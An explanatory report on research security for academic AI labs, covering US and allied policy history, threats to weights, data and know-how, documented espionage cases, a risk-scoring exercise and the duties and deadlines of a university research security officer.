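# Research security for academic AI work: threats, rules and the research security officer

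## What research security is and how it reached university AI labs

Research security means protecting research from theft, misuse and covert foreign influence while keeping it open to legitimate collaboration. Universities check partners and funders, ask researchers to disclose their foreign ties, and guard the data and equipment they do not intend to share. US officials adopted the term between 2019 and 2021, mainly out of concern about China, although many of the rules also cover Russia, Iran and North Korea. Artificial intelligence is one of the fields where research security matters most, because armies and companies want the same methods and university AI labs publish most of what they do.

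### An ordinary AI lab

A typical university AI lab has a professor or two, a group of doctoral students, a few postdoctoral researchers and a changing set of visitors. They present their work at conferences, often after posting the paper and code online for anyone to download. They train their models on a cluster, a pool of powerful processors shared with other departments, so many people who have never met have accounts on the same machines. Government agencies fund much of the work, and technology companies fund some of it through grants, free computing time and summer internships. Some professors also hold part-time jobs at companies. The same disks may therefore hold unpublished results, a sponsor's confidential data and code for the next paper.

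Many people in university AI labs come from abroad. Temporary visa holders earned 58 percent of US doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, and citizens and permanent residents earned 37 percent, according to *The United States Should Retain International Graduates to Meet Demand* (2025) from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank. Across all science and engineering, temporary visa holders earned about 36 percent of doctorates (16,773 of 46,394), according to *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The computing figure is a fair proxy for AI, since Inside Higher Ed reported that AI was the most popular speciality among new computing doctorates in North America, chosen by 28 percent of them.

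Foreign demand for doctoral places is still growing. The Computing Research Association's annual survey of computing departments, the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, recorded 29,071 international applications to doctoral programmes in 2025 and 6,419 domestic ones. However, it also found that the number of newly admitted computer science doctoral students fell by 15 percent that year.

### Weights, code and dual use

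Suppose such a lab builds a tracking model for wildlife surveys. A drone films a herd, and the model marks every animal in each frame and follows each one as the camera moves, so that ecologists do not count the same antelope twice. The students produce the model with training code, a program that repeatedly shows a neural network labelled frames, thousands in all, measures how far its guesses are from the labels, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run and alter the model. A tracker with 50 million weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 100 megabytes. Anyone who can read the file can copy it to a memory stick and leave the original in place.

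The same model could follow vehicles or people. A military user would have to retrain it on different footage, but much of the difficult part, steady tracking from a moving camera, would carry over. The model is therefore dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military or otherwise harmful purposes. With the paper alone, a competent outside group can rebuild the tracker if it has the footage, time and computing power. The training code removes much of the guesswork, and the weights make it unnecessary to train the tracker.

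Research can be dual-use even if nobody in the lab had a military use in mind. So much of AI is dual-use in this sense that the label alone does little to help a lab decide which of its projects need care.

### What the term covers, and what it does not

Congress has passed many provisions on research security without defining it. The working definition, from the White House science office, covers misappropriation of research that harms national or economic security, related violations of research integrity, and interference by foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) traces how this definition grew out of the older idea of research integrity, and the two still overlap.

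Research integrity concerns honest methods and accurate reporting, whether or not a foreign state is involved. A student who invents a benchmark score violates it. A professor who hides a paid post at a foreign university also violates it, but this is a research security problem too, because a funding agency cannot judge a conflict of interest it does not know about.

A good part of research security depends on cybersecurity, which protects computers and networks. But a visitor with a valid password can copy the tracker's weights without breaking through a firewall. Classified work involves information that the government declares secret and limits to people with a clearance, and most university AI labs do none of it. Research security applies mainly to work that the government has left open. The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy in this area deals with researchers'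 relationships and behaviour and mostly leaves the content of the research alone.

### Fundamental research and the case for openness

The decision to leave that work open dates from the Cold War. In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration feared that American science was strengthening the Soviet military, and some called for controls on scientific papers and meetings. The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main federal funder of academic research, sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's panel concluded in 1982 that a great deal of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to this.

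President Reagan cited that finding when he issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, on 21 September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as scientific and engineering work, whether basic or applied, that researchers would normally publish and share widely with others in their field. The definition excludes proprietary research, industrial development and product design. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work, and it must consider whether to do so before awarding the grant. The government may not restrict how a university conducts or reports unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

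That last exception leaves room for other controls, most importantly export-control law, which has its own test for exempting fundamental research. The academic community was still relieved, but a commentary of the time, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum that could let the administration tighten restrictions again. Later administrations kept the policy. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it for the Bush administration in 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks, and Ashton Carter did so for the Pentagon in 2010.

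NSDD-189 rests on the argument that openness is a national advantage. Researchers check and reuse results faster when they can read them, and a country with many strong labs is well placed to reuse them first. Openness also attracts people from abroad. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, reported in *Fundamental Research Security* (2019) that between 1995 and 2015 the number of American full-time graduate students in computer science rose from 8,627 to 12,539, while the number of international students rose from 7,883 to 45,970. Around 70 percent of foreign doctoral graduates in computer science and mathematics stayed in the United States for ten years or more. On these figures, if a rule drove foreign students away, the country would lose a large part of its workforce in these fields.

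Computing researchers still make this case. In *Reclaiming the Future*, a paper for the Computing Research Association, Aiken, Jensen and colleagues (2025) argue that restrictions on how scientists interact inevitably slow progress, and they call on Congress to reaffirm NSDD-189. They speak for the people who would be restricted, and they do not measure the slowdown. Some slowdown is plausible, but its size is harder to establish.

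The argument is also weaker than in 1985 in one respect, because it works best for a country with a clear lead. JASON returned to the subject in 2024, in a study NSF commissioned to meet a demand from Congress. By then, as the Congressional Research Service summarises it, civilian technology mattered more to military power, academic research had moved closer to commercial products, and China had become a serious competitor with a policy of joining civilian and military development. An AI lab fits that description fairly well. JASON nonetheless concluded that the principles of NSDD-189 remained valid.

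### From research integrity to research security

The recent turn towards research security began in August 2018, when Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, warned universities that foreign entities were running systematic programmes to influence the agency's researchers and peer reviewers. That same month, Congress told the Pentagon to work with universities against undue foreign influence. The National Science Foundation then asked the JASON advisory group whether some areas of fundamental research needed new controls.

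JASON reviewed classified and public evidence and sorted what it found into reward, deception, coercion and theft. It did not treat reward as wrong in itself, since American universities also recruit with high salaries and well-equipped laboratories. Reward became a problem when a contract required a researcher to hide the arrangement, because the foreign side could then use the secret to threaten the researcher. JASON judged that the Chinese government's efforts were probably the largest and best organised. It also said that the scale of the problem remained "poorly defined". Some cases that investigators had read as theft looked to JASON like ordinary sharing between a supervisor and a former postdoctoral researcher.

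From this JASON concluded that universities and agencies could handle many of the problems as matters of research integrity, by requiring full disclosure of outside commitments and treating a failure to disclose as presumptive misconduct. JASON advised against closing off whole areas of research. The Federation of American Scientists reported that JASON did not think anyone could draw a workable boundary around a broad field. The tracking model illustrates the difficulty, since the mathematics is the same for antelopes and trucks. But JASON had no count of the losses to weigh against the benefits of openness, so its conclusion was a judgement about which risk was worse.

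On 14 January 2021, in the last week of his first term, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33). It kept NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research and described openness as the basis of American innovation. It also said that some foreign governments, including China's, were exploiting that openness to avoid the costs and risks of doing the research themselves. The memorandum directed agencies to require fuller disclosure from the researchers they fund and to require large recipients of federal money to run research security programmes. The Biden administration kept it and wrote the guidance for carrying it out, making research security a bipartisan policy.

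Congress put much of this into law with the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The act requires researchers who apply for federal awards to certify that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment program (a foreign recruitment arrangement with forbidden terms, such as a requirement to hide the relationship). It also gave NSF a research security office and made training a condition of funding, according to *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026) by the Association of American Universities (AAU). Another provision, which is in tension with JASON's 2019 advice, required NSF to plan how to identify research areas that might involve access to controlled or classified information.

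Much of the law took effect later. The Department of Energy began requiring the training in May 2025 and NSF in December 2025, and the National Institutes of Health and NASA followed in 2026. In 2025, President Trump ordered stricter enforcement of the rules on reporting foreign gifts, and the Department of Education opened a new reporting portal in January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*.

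The Pentagon went furthest. Recent defence acts bar it from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with any institution on its Section 1286 list, which covers foreign institutions that it says raise the risk of misappropriation. The July 2026 edition named 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon: 30 universities took 80+ termination actions*. In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, as Peck reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). By 19 October it had announced more than 80 "termination-related actions", in a release that The St Kitts Nevis Observer printed as *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. Some of the actions were precautionary and concerned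 organisations that were not on the list, but the release did not give their number. A count of ended partnerships also does not measure how many leaks were prevented.

The basis for suspicion has shifted. In 2019 JASON focused on whether researchers had been honest about their foreign ties. Under the Section 1286 rule, a lab can lose Pentagon money even over a fully disclosed collaboration, because of who the partner is. NSDD-189 remains in force, and labs may still publish their fundamental research, but a legal overview on Mondaq in March 2026 described the premise that openness is a strength as under pressure. A proposed amendment to the 2026 defence act would have gone further by requiring universities to track certain Pentagon-funded researchers after they left, but it did not pass.

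Other governments adopted similar policies in the same years. In the United Kingdom, the security agencies launched a campaign called Trusted Research in 2019, and the government added an advice team for universities in 2021. Canada issued guidelines on research partnerships in 2021 and since 2024 has refused federal grants in sensitive fields, including AI, to researchers with ties to listed foreign institutions. European Union member states adopted a non-binding joint recommendation on research security in May 2024. *The Securitization of Science* (Wagner, 2026) describes the European regime as more formal than before but still fragmented, and identifies computer science as the field that US research security measures target most explicitly.

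### Two questions

Does any of this work reduce leakage, and what does it cost open research?

Leakage means the loss of something a lab had not chosen to release, such as unpublished results, model weights or a sponsor's data. It does not include a foreign engineer reading the lab's published paper, even if the paper proves useful to an army. Leaks are hard to count because copying a file leaves the original in place and the person who copied it has good reason to keep quiet. JASON could not establish how often theft occurred, even with access to classified evidence.

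Research security measures can take up hours with forms, end university partnerships and deter students from applying. The lost applicants are harder to see because they don't appear in any lab's records. As the Congressional Research Service notes, restrictions that slow discovery may also weaken national and economic security, so a measure could stop some thefts and still leave the country that adopted it less secure.

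## Working out what an AI lab could lose, to whom and by which route

A lab cannot protect everything on its disks, and it intends to publish much of it. Before it buys software or writes rules, it needs a threat model, which is a written account of what it could lose, who would want it and how they could get it. For each item, the lab should ask how much more a thief would gain than someone who waits for the paper or downloads a free model. The gain is often small, and when it is large, the reason is usually that the lab has data nobody else has.

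### What the lab holds

Most discussions of AI security begin with model weights. RAND, a US policy research organisation, devoted a 2024 report to protecting the weights of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Few university labs own such weights. More often a lab takes an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and trains it further for its own purpose, so someone who steals the result gains only what the lab added.

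A university lab would lose very little if someone stole the weights of its general-purpose language model. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and several of the leading ones are Chinese, so a Chinese laboratory has little reason to steal a weaker model from a university. A specialised model trained on private footage or medical records is a more likely target because it may do something no free model does. Its weights can also reveal part of the training data, since models memorise some examples and an attacker can sometimes extract them.

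Labs release much of their code with their papers, so a thief mainly gets it a few months early. The private version may still be worth stealing for its data-cleaning scripts and logs of failed runs. Researchers also leave passwords in code by mistake, and a thief can use those to get into other systems. Someone who obtains unpublished methods can publish or patent them first, until the paper appears and the methods lose their value as secrets.

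The lab will never publish sensitive datasets such as hospital records or a sponsor's drone footage, so a thief gets material that would otherwise have stayed private. The theft also harms people outside the lab, such as patients, who cannot change a leaked diagnosis as they could a leaked password.

A lab can lose computing time, which is easy to forget because nobody can carry it away. An intruder who gets an account on the cluster can run jobs there, taking time from other users. This access may be more useful than any stored file to a group that cannot buy advanced processors because of export controls or cost.

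Some labs also have access to AI companies' models, because the companies let outside researchers test new models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. These models are far more valuable than the labs' own. Louise Marie Hurel and two co-authors at RUSI, a British defence think tank, studied this access. The risks range from leaked intellectual property to tampering with the model, and Hurel described them as "poorly mapped", according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. A free open-weight model is a poor substitute for an unreleased one, which may be able to do things that no public model can.

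Finally, a lab could lose know-how, such as a sense of which data to throw out or why a training run has gone wrong. Papers leave most of it out. In a joint address with the FBI in 2022, MI5, Britain's domestic security service, told people working in AI and other advanced fields that their know-how was probably of interest to the Chinese Communist Party. A lab cannot encrypt know-how, and it should not try to stop people taking it with them, since training people who then leave is a large part of what a university does. It becomes a security problem when somebody secretly buys it from a researcher or forces the researcher to give it up.

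### Who wants it, and why labs are slow to notice

*Securing the UK's AI Research Ecosystem* (2025) is the fullest British account of the threat to academic AI. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, led the work, with co-authors at Cardiff University. They named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the states that pose the greatest threat, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*.

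CETaS gave several reasons why these states would want AI research. The datasets behind a model can reveal something about defence planning or intelligence work. A hostile state can turn the methods to other purposes, and it may be able to reverse engineer an advance from partial information. Defensive research, including work on AI safety, is not automatically low-risk. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* gave the example of an attacker who steals a tool for detecting misuse and studies it to find ways around it.

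A state is rarely a single actor. An intelligence service may want better tools for spying, while a military university wants results for its own projects and a state-backed company wants a product. Some of the people a lab should worry about have no link to a foreign government. Criminals can extort money from a hospital whose records they hold, and a postdoc may copy the group's code because it would be useful in the next job. Most public cases concern China. JASON judged China's efforts the largest, but investigators have also focused most on China, so the public record is a poor guide to how much of the threat comes from each country.

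CETaS found that awareness of these risks is uneven, which it attributes more to incentives than to ignorance. Academics are under pressure to be transparent, and journals often reject papers submitted without data and code. Early collaboration tends to be informal, and when a project raises a security question, the individual researcher often has to judge how someone might misuse work that has barely begun. Government advice is spread across many departments and is not binding, so researchers have little reason to spend time on it. Funding shortages also tempt some academics to take money from dubious sources, or to move to better-paid posts at organisations that can exploit what they know.

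Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025) reports that academics must carry out slow checks on foreign partners without a clear view of current threats. CETaS's thirteen recommendations included regular official guidance on high-risk institutions and compulsory training for new staff and research students. CETaS also proposed standard risk assessments before publication, according to DIGIT.

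The account of incentives is convincing, but it does not establish how often anyone steals AI research from a British university. CETaS itself asked for case studies of intercepted or disrupted threats, which suggests that academics had few to learn from. *State Threats and Universities* (2025), a set of case studies from Coventry University's research repository, fills part of that gap by drawing on interviews with UK universities about incidents and near misses. Because the universities described their own experiences, the cases are better for learning how incidents unfold than for estimating how common they are.

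### Hacking and insiders

The best-documented hacking campaign against universities required little technical skill. In March 2018 the US Justice Department charged nine Iranians with breaking into the accounts of professors at 144 American and 176 foreign universities. According to the indictment, they emailed professors while posing as academics who had enjoyed one of their recent articles. The emails linked to a fake copy of the university's login page, where the professors entered their passwords. Prosecutors said the group took more than 30 terabytes of academic data and worked partly for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

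The indictment is only an accusation, but it is specific about the method and the scale. It is weaker evidence of what an AI lab would lose, because much of the stolen material it describes was journals, dissertations and electronic books. There is much less public evidence that anyone has hacked a university to take model weights. But the same fake login page would work on a student with access to the cluster, so a lab has good reason to plan for such an attack.

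Tromblay (2025) called insiders the most damaging route for Chinese economic espionage in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a study for the think tank ITIF. That judgement covers American industry and defence as a whole, and company employees committed the best-proven insider thefts of AI secrets.

A much-cited university case concerns physics research at Duke and is described in *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In 2006 a Duke lab with Air Force funding built a prototype "invisibility cloak" that deflected microwaves. Ruopeng Liu, a doctoral student on the project, encouraged a collaboration with a Chinese lab, and the Duke faculty approved it. Liu allegedly passed proprietary work to China without Duke's knowledge. The university lost patent and licensing income, and others published first. By 2018 Chinese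 state media were reporting mass production of related materials for stealth.

The committee describes the transfer as alleged, and it is hard to know how much of the later production depended on it. Still, the case shows how two routes can work together. The approved collaboration gave Liu an ordinary reason to send material to China, so a colleague who noticed the traffic would have had little cause for alarm. An AI lab with a shared code repository has the same difficulty telling improper transfers from routine ones.

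### Joint projects and the count of 1,400 papers

Joint research has the largest published numbers of any route. In the same September 2025 report, the House committee counted about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and had Chinese partners. Just over half involved what the committee called China's defence research and industrial base. The fields included hypersonics, semiconductors and AI.

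The committee's staff searched publication databases for papers that credited the Pentagon and listed an author at a Chinese institution, then used mainly Chinese-language sources to trace the institutions' military links. The committee tied the papers to more than 300 grants. An Associated Press story in The Independent, *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025), reported about 700 grants worth more than $2.5 billion. The two figures differ so much that neither is safe to use without knowing how the grants were counted.

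One case that comes close to AI is a 2025 paper on Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical way to describe a series of choices whose results are partly random. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and Arizona State University wrote it with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Beihang University, which the US put on an export blacklist in 2001. A US Navy grant that helped fund the paper was for planning the missions of drone swarms under attack. The committee considered the military use obvious. But Markov decision processes are textbook material, and a grant's title describes what the sponsor hopes for, which may be very different from what one paper contains. The committee did not show that the Chinese authors saw any Navy-funded work beyond what they helped to publish.

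Military Times later reported two errors in the committee's work, which had relied partly on AI tools. The committee had named a state laboratory in Wuhan as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one of them, which had no American authors and no US federal money. The committee had also treated a paper on single-electron transistors by a Chinese military-affiliated author as Pentagon-funded, when the paper only referred to work that the US military had funded. A case study in the committee's report, on a paper co-written at China's National University of Defense Technology, fits the description of this second paper. Committee officials declined to comment.

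Two mistakes among 1,400 papers do not overturn the count, but they show that nobody outside the committee knows the error rate, and one seems to be among the handful of cases that the committee chose to describe in detail. The committee's definition of "defence base" affects the headline share more than these mistakes do. It covers every university that China's defence-industry agency helps to administer, including Shanghai Jiao Tong, a large general university. A narrower definition would give a number well below 700.

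Even a perfect count of joint papers would not measure leaks, since the American authors chose to publish the results. Two co-authors may never have exchanged data, for example if a third author worked with each of them separately. Papers also appear long after the work is done, so an author may have done the research at a different institution from the one listed. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities told Military Times that earlier investigators had confused co-authorship with shared access to data, and old ties with current ones. Universities have an interest in making this point, but it is correct. The Independent noted that joint research with a Chinese institution was not generally illegal just because the institution was on a US government list.

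A joint paper does give the lab a reason to ask what the partner could see that a reader of the paper could not. If the Chinese co-author had an account on the cluster or access to the raw data, the lab has something to check. The Pentagon has ordered a year-long damage assessment of selected projects, including some that the committee flagged. The assessment should be better evidence than the count, provided that the assessors look at access and don't just count bylines again.

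Parallax Advanced Research, a nonprofit with US government funding, identified at least 14 projects since 2017 that involved investigators with simultaneous ties to Chinese state laboratories, surveillance bodies or military institutions, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *US Intel Funded Projects Riddled With Chinese Gov't-Linked Researchers*. IARPA, the agency that funds high-risk research for the US intelligence services, supported all 14.

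The example closest to AI comes from BRIAR, an IARPA programme to recognise people by their faces, body shape and gait. Parallax said that the lead investigator of an $11 million BRIAR project, a professor at Michigan State University, had also worked on Chinese government-funded projects, including similar gait research at a university in Shenzhen. Michigan State declined to discuss the findings. If the account is right, the overlap in subject gives IARPA good reason to ask whether anything passed between the two projects, but it does not establish that anything did.

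The Parallax report does not independently confirm the House count, because both studies depend partly on the same person's methods. L.J. Eads, Parallax's director of research intelligence, co-wrote its report. A biography from ISDP, a Swedish think tank, also lists Eads as the founder of Data Abyss, a platform for mapping research networks, and the House committee thanked Eads in that role for data and software.

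### Hidden funders

A risky funder can be harder to spot than a joint project. On 30 September 2026 MI5 warned universities about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), a funder that some researchers may never have heard of. MI5 said CGTRI exists mainly to pay for academic research that improves the espionage capabilities of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. More than 100 UK-linked academics had contributed to its projects, on topics including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding a message inside an ordinary file such as a picture). The alert was the first of its kind that MI5 had published independently, according to The Straits Times' *Britain accuses China of using academics to spy on AI*.

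According to *‘Imaginary and purely fabricated’* (Stan, 2026), MI5 said that many people and institutions had dealt with CGTRI in good faith because the institute's links to the ministry were obscure. It also said that some academics may not have known that CGTRI was paying. A researcher could therefore know the funder's name without knowing whom it served, or know only the Chinese university that passed the money on. Some coverage went further than MI5 and gave the impression that all 100 academics were deceived.

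That second possibility is very hard for a university to check. *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026), from Wonkhe, which covers higher education policy, pointed out that the UK has no national database of international research collaborations, and that even with one, tracing the original source of a foreign partner's money would be difficult. Wonkhe also inferred from the alert's unusual publicity that quiet warnings to university leaders had not worked well enough.

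China's government rejected the accusation as "imaginary and purely fabricated", and outsiders cannot examine the intelligence behind MI5's claim. It is still reasonable for a lab to act on the warning. Identifying the fronts of foreign intelligence services is MI5's job, and the security minister wrote to every vice-chancellor on the strength of the finding. The finding also means that academics who carry on could be prosecuted. The claim about what China gained is less certain. China Money Network's *MI5 Issues Spy Alert to UK Universities Over Chinese Front Company* (2026), which summarises a Guardian story, says MI5 believes it has clear evidence that sensitive information reached Chinese intelligence, but the summary does not identify any of it.

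A funder who pays for steganography research gets experts working on a problem it chose, and it benefits even if they publish every result. This may be a greater harm here than theft, and a lab that looks only for missing files would not notice it.

### Recruitment and coercion

Recruiters target people for their know-how. In June 2026 the security agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to recruit people with access to information they wanted. MI5's director-general had said in 2025 that their methods included fake job adverts. City AM's *MI5 boss warns British businesses over Chinese spying risk* reported in 2023 that, by MI5's account, suspected agents had approached more than 20,000 Britons. That figure covers every profession and includes approaches that failed.

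Court records give firmer evidence on individual cases. A US jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to Pentagon investigators about taking part in a Chinese talent programme. In October 2026 the House committee released more than 700 pages of National Science Foundation investigation files on undisclosed foreign posts, pay and talent programmes, according to The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act*. Records like these can prove that a researcher hid a relationship, but proof of concealment, such as Lieber's conviction for lying, does not establish whether the researcher also handed over something the lab had meant to keep.

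There is a well-documented British case of coercion, although it did not involve AI. Laura Murphy, a professor at Sheffield Hallam University, studied the forced labour of Uyghurs in Chinese supply chains. The BBC and the Guardian reported in November 2025 that Chinese state security officers had questioned a member of the university's staff in China in 2024 and made clear that they wanted the research to stop. China had also blocked the university's websites, which made it harder to recruit Chinese students. In early 2025 the university told Murphy not to continue the work. It reversed the decision and apologised that October, after she began legal action.

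The evidence is unusually good because Murphy obtained the university's internal documents. They do not show how much the pressure mattered, since the university also faced a defamation claim and said it had been unable to get the insurance it needed. For some months the university could not freely choose a research topic, although it lost no secrets. That loss of freedom falls within the definition of research security, even though it would not appear on a list of files and passwords. An AI lab that studies surveillance technology could face the same pressure, particularly if its university depends on fees from Chinese students or employs staff in China.

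Evidence from AI-related fields is weaker. Strider's *From Innovation to Weaponization* (2025) repeats a report that Chinese agents posing as students had targeted Stanford researchers, and that scholarship programmes served as a means of pressure. Strider sells intelligence on such risks and did not itself investigate the case. A lab should still take the possibility seriously, if only because a student with family in China may be unable to refuse a request or report it.

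### Reading what is already public

An adversary can also read the paper and download the data. One of Parallax's cases is a better example of this than of a leak. IARPA's BABEL programme aimed to build speech transcription for any new language within a week. In 2018, researchers from a Chinese military unit and from American and Chinese universities used BABEL recordings in a published experiment, and members of the unit filed a related patent in China. This is good evidence that the Chinese military found the data useful. But the unit did not need to steal the recordings, because the Linguistic Data Consortium, an American body that supplies speech and text data to researchers, had been distributing them since 2016.

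For most AI work, foreign armies probably learn more from what labs release publicly than by any other route. Securing a lab's computers does not affect this, so the lab can act only before release. The table below therefore values each asset by what a thief would gain beyond the public version.

| Asset | What theft adds to what is public | Who would want it | Likeliest routes |
|---|---|---|---|
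| Model weights | Little for a general model, a great deal for one trained on private data | Armed forces, companies | Insiders, hacking |
| Code | A few months' lead and the parts the lab leaves out | Rival labs, companies | Insiders, joint projects |
| Unpublished methods | The chance to publish or patent first | Rival labs, military universities | Joint projects, hidden funders |
| Sensitive datasets | All of it | Intelligence services, criminals | Hacking, careless insiders |
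| Computing time | Processor hours the taker cannot buy | Criminals, groups without advanced chips | Stolen passwords, shared accounts |
| Partners' unreleased models | Abilities not yet on the market | Companies, intelligence services | Hacking, insiders |
| Know-how | What papers leave out | Companies, universities, states | Recruitment, coercion, hidden funders |

### Scoring three projects

Suppose a lab has three projects: a language model that it will release openly, a defence-funded vision system for drones, and a model trained on hospital records. For each project, the lab picks the asset whose loss would matter most, scores it from 1 to 5 on value to an adversary, ease of access and harm if lost, and multiplies the three scores. Value here means what the adversary would gain by stealing the asset, beyond what it can get for free.

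| Project | Asset scored | Value | Ease of access | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open language model | Weights before release | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Drone vision system | Sponsor's footage and weights trained on it | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| Hospital model | Patient records and weights trained on them | 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 |

The language model is the easiest to take, since its weights sit on a cluster that several departments share. But a thief would gain little, because better models are free to download and the lab will release this one in a few months. The lab should still guard against tampering, because altering the weights before release would affect everyone who downloaded them. The scores leave out this risk because they measure only loss.

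The drone system scores highest. An adversary could learn the general method from the paper, but the footage shows what the sponsor's cameras see and where tracking fails. Only the project team has access to the footage, which makes it harder to take than the language model, but the team includes a visitor and two students who will soon leave, so the lab gives it a 3. The hospital model's records stay on a locked-down server at the hospital, and only two researchers can log in. Criminals would be more interested in the records than an army would. The harm is a 5 because the lab could never undo it.

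These scores are judgements, and their products are useful only for ranking the projects. If the lab lowers the drone system's value from 4 to 2, its product falls to 24 and the hospital model ranks first. Value to an adversary is the score academics are least able to judge, so it makes sense for two people to score separately and to ask the sponsor, who may know more about who is interested.

Ease of access is the number the lab has the most control over, and the lab can raise it as well as lower it. If a researcher copies the hospital records to the shared cluster to speed up training, ease of access rises from 2 to 5 and the product from 30 to 75, well above the drone system's.

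## Setting up the research security officer's job

Many universities have a research security officer who coordinates their protections. The officer is responsible for noticing, for example, when hospital records move from a locked server to a shared cluster, and for knowing whom to call. The officer seldom runs the protections alone, because the export-control staff, the computer security team and the grants office already do much of the work. Without an officer, however, each office may see only its own part of a risky project.

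### Who has to appoint one

No government-wide US rule requires a university to appoint a research security officer, although an earlier version of the rules came close. The White House's January 2022 guidance on carrying out NSPM-33, the 2021 presidential memorandum on research security, told agencies to make research organisations designate a research security point of contact and publish a way to reach that person. Iowa State University's *Research Security Programs* repeats this passage, which did not specify the contact's rank, qualifications or powers. Iowa State named its vice president for research, who has many other duties.

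The White House science office, then under Arati Prabhakar, issued the final version in July 2024. *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024) replaced all the earlier text on research security programmes and did not mention a point of contact. A university must certify that it operates a programme, but it can therefore decide who runs it.

The guidelines apply to universities, nonprofit research institutes and federally funded research centres that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money, averaged over three years in 2022 dollars. The threshold is based on the whole university's funding, so the rules can cover an AI lab with one small grant if the medical school brings in the rest.

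Each programme needs four elements:

- **Cybersecurity:** the university runs a programme consistent with a resource from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.
- **Foreign travel security:** covered individuals who travel abroad for work take training at least every six years, and the university keeps a record of their trips if an agency decides that an award is risky enough.
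- **Research security training:** every covered individual completes it.
- **Export-control training:** covered individuals who work with controlled technology complete it.

NSPM-33 listed insider threats separately, but the guidelines leave them to the general training. Universities must also have safeguards against discrimination, including by national origin. Much of this is training, and a university could meet all of these requirements without checking who can open which folders on an AI lab's cluster.

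For the cybersecurity element, EDUCAUSE Review's *FDP/EDUCAUSE Research Cybersecurity Program Effective Practices* (2026) points out that the NIST report suggests helpful practices but contains no requirements, so it is unclear what being consistent with the report means. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, and the Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which agencies and universities work to reduce grant paperwork, wrote a set of practices to fill this gap. Under these practices, the head of each project would attest, before a proposal goes out, that the whole team understands its cybersecurity duties and will fulfil them. The government body drafting the common requirements has recommended the practices, but they are not yet binding.

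### Where the deadlines stand

The guidelines gave each agency six months to submit a plan and up to six more to put its policy into effect. Universities would then have at most 18 months to comply. If every agency had used all the time allowed, the last deadline would have fallen in January 2027. Many planning documents cite July 2026 instead. BakerHostetler's *Are You Tracking the Right NSPM-33 Research Security Program Deadline*, a law firm's guide, calls that date inaccurate because the compliance period starts separately for each agency. A university with grants from five agencies could therefore have five deadlines.

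The agencies have fallen well behind this schedule. COGR's *Quick Reference Table of Current & Upcoming Federal Research Security Requirements* (2025) shows that, at the end of September 2025, none of the agencies in the table below required a university to certify a complete programme. COGR is an association of research universities that tracks federal rules. Several agencies now require researchers to certify their own training, under a separate rule with its own dates. The University of Maine's *Training for Research Security* gives the date for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and UCLA's *NASA Research Security Training Requirement* gives NASA's.

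| Agency | Certifying the whole programme, September 2025 | Certifying researchers' training |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | In preparation | Since December 2025 |
| NIH | Announced for January 2026, then withdrawn | For applications due from 25 May 2026 |
| Department of Energy | No date listed | Since May 2025 |
| NASA | In preparation | Since 5 August 2026 |
| The Pentagon | In preparation | In preparation in September 2025 |
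| NIST | Not required, but applicants must describe their processes | Applicants must say how they will handle it |

NIH came closest to setting a firm deadline. It announced that universities would have to certify their programmes with applications from 25 January 2026, then withdrew the notice in September 2025. Universities would have had to certify that they met cybersecurity and foreign travel standards the government had still not finished. On 25 November 2026 EDUCAUSE Review reported that universities were still waiting for official confirmation of the final requirements. A university should treat any date it has for certifying the whole programme as an estimate. The training dates are firm, and a lab that misses one can lose an application.

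### State laws and other named posts

A 2023 Texas law, Senate Bill 1565, requires the governing board of each public university to adopt a research security policy and designate a research security officer, whose duties include handling classified information and reporting on foreign influence. Florida law requires public universities with research budgets of $10 million or more to designate an office to screen foreign applicants for research jobs. Private universities in either state may have no such duty.

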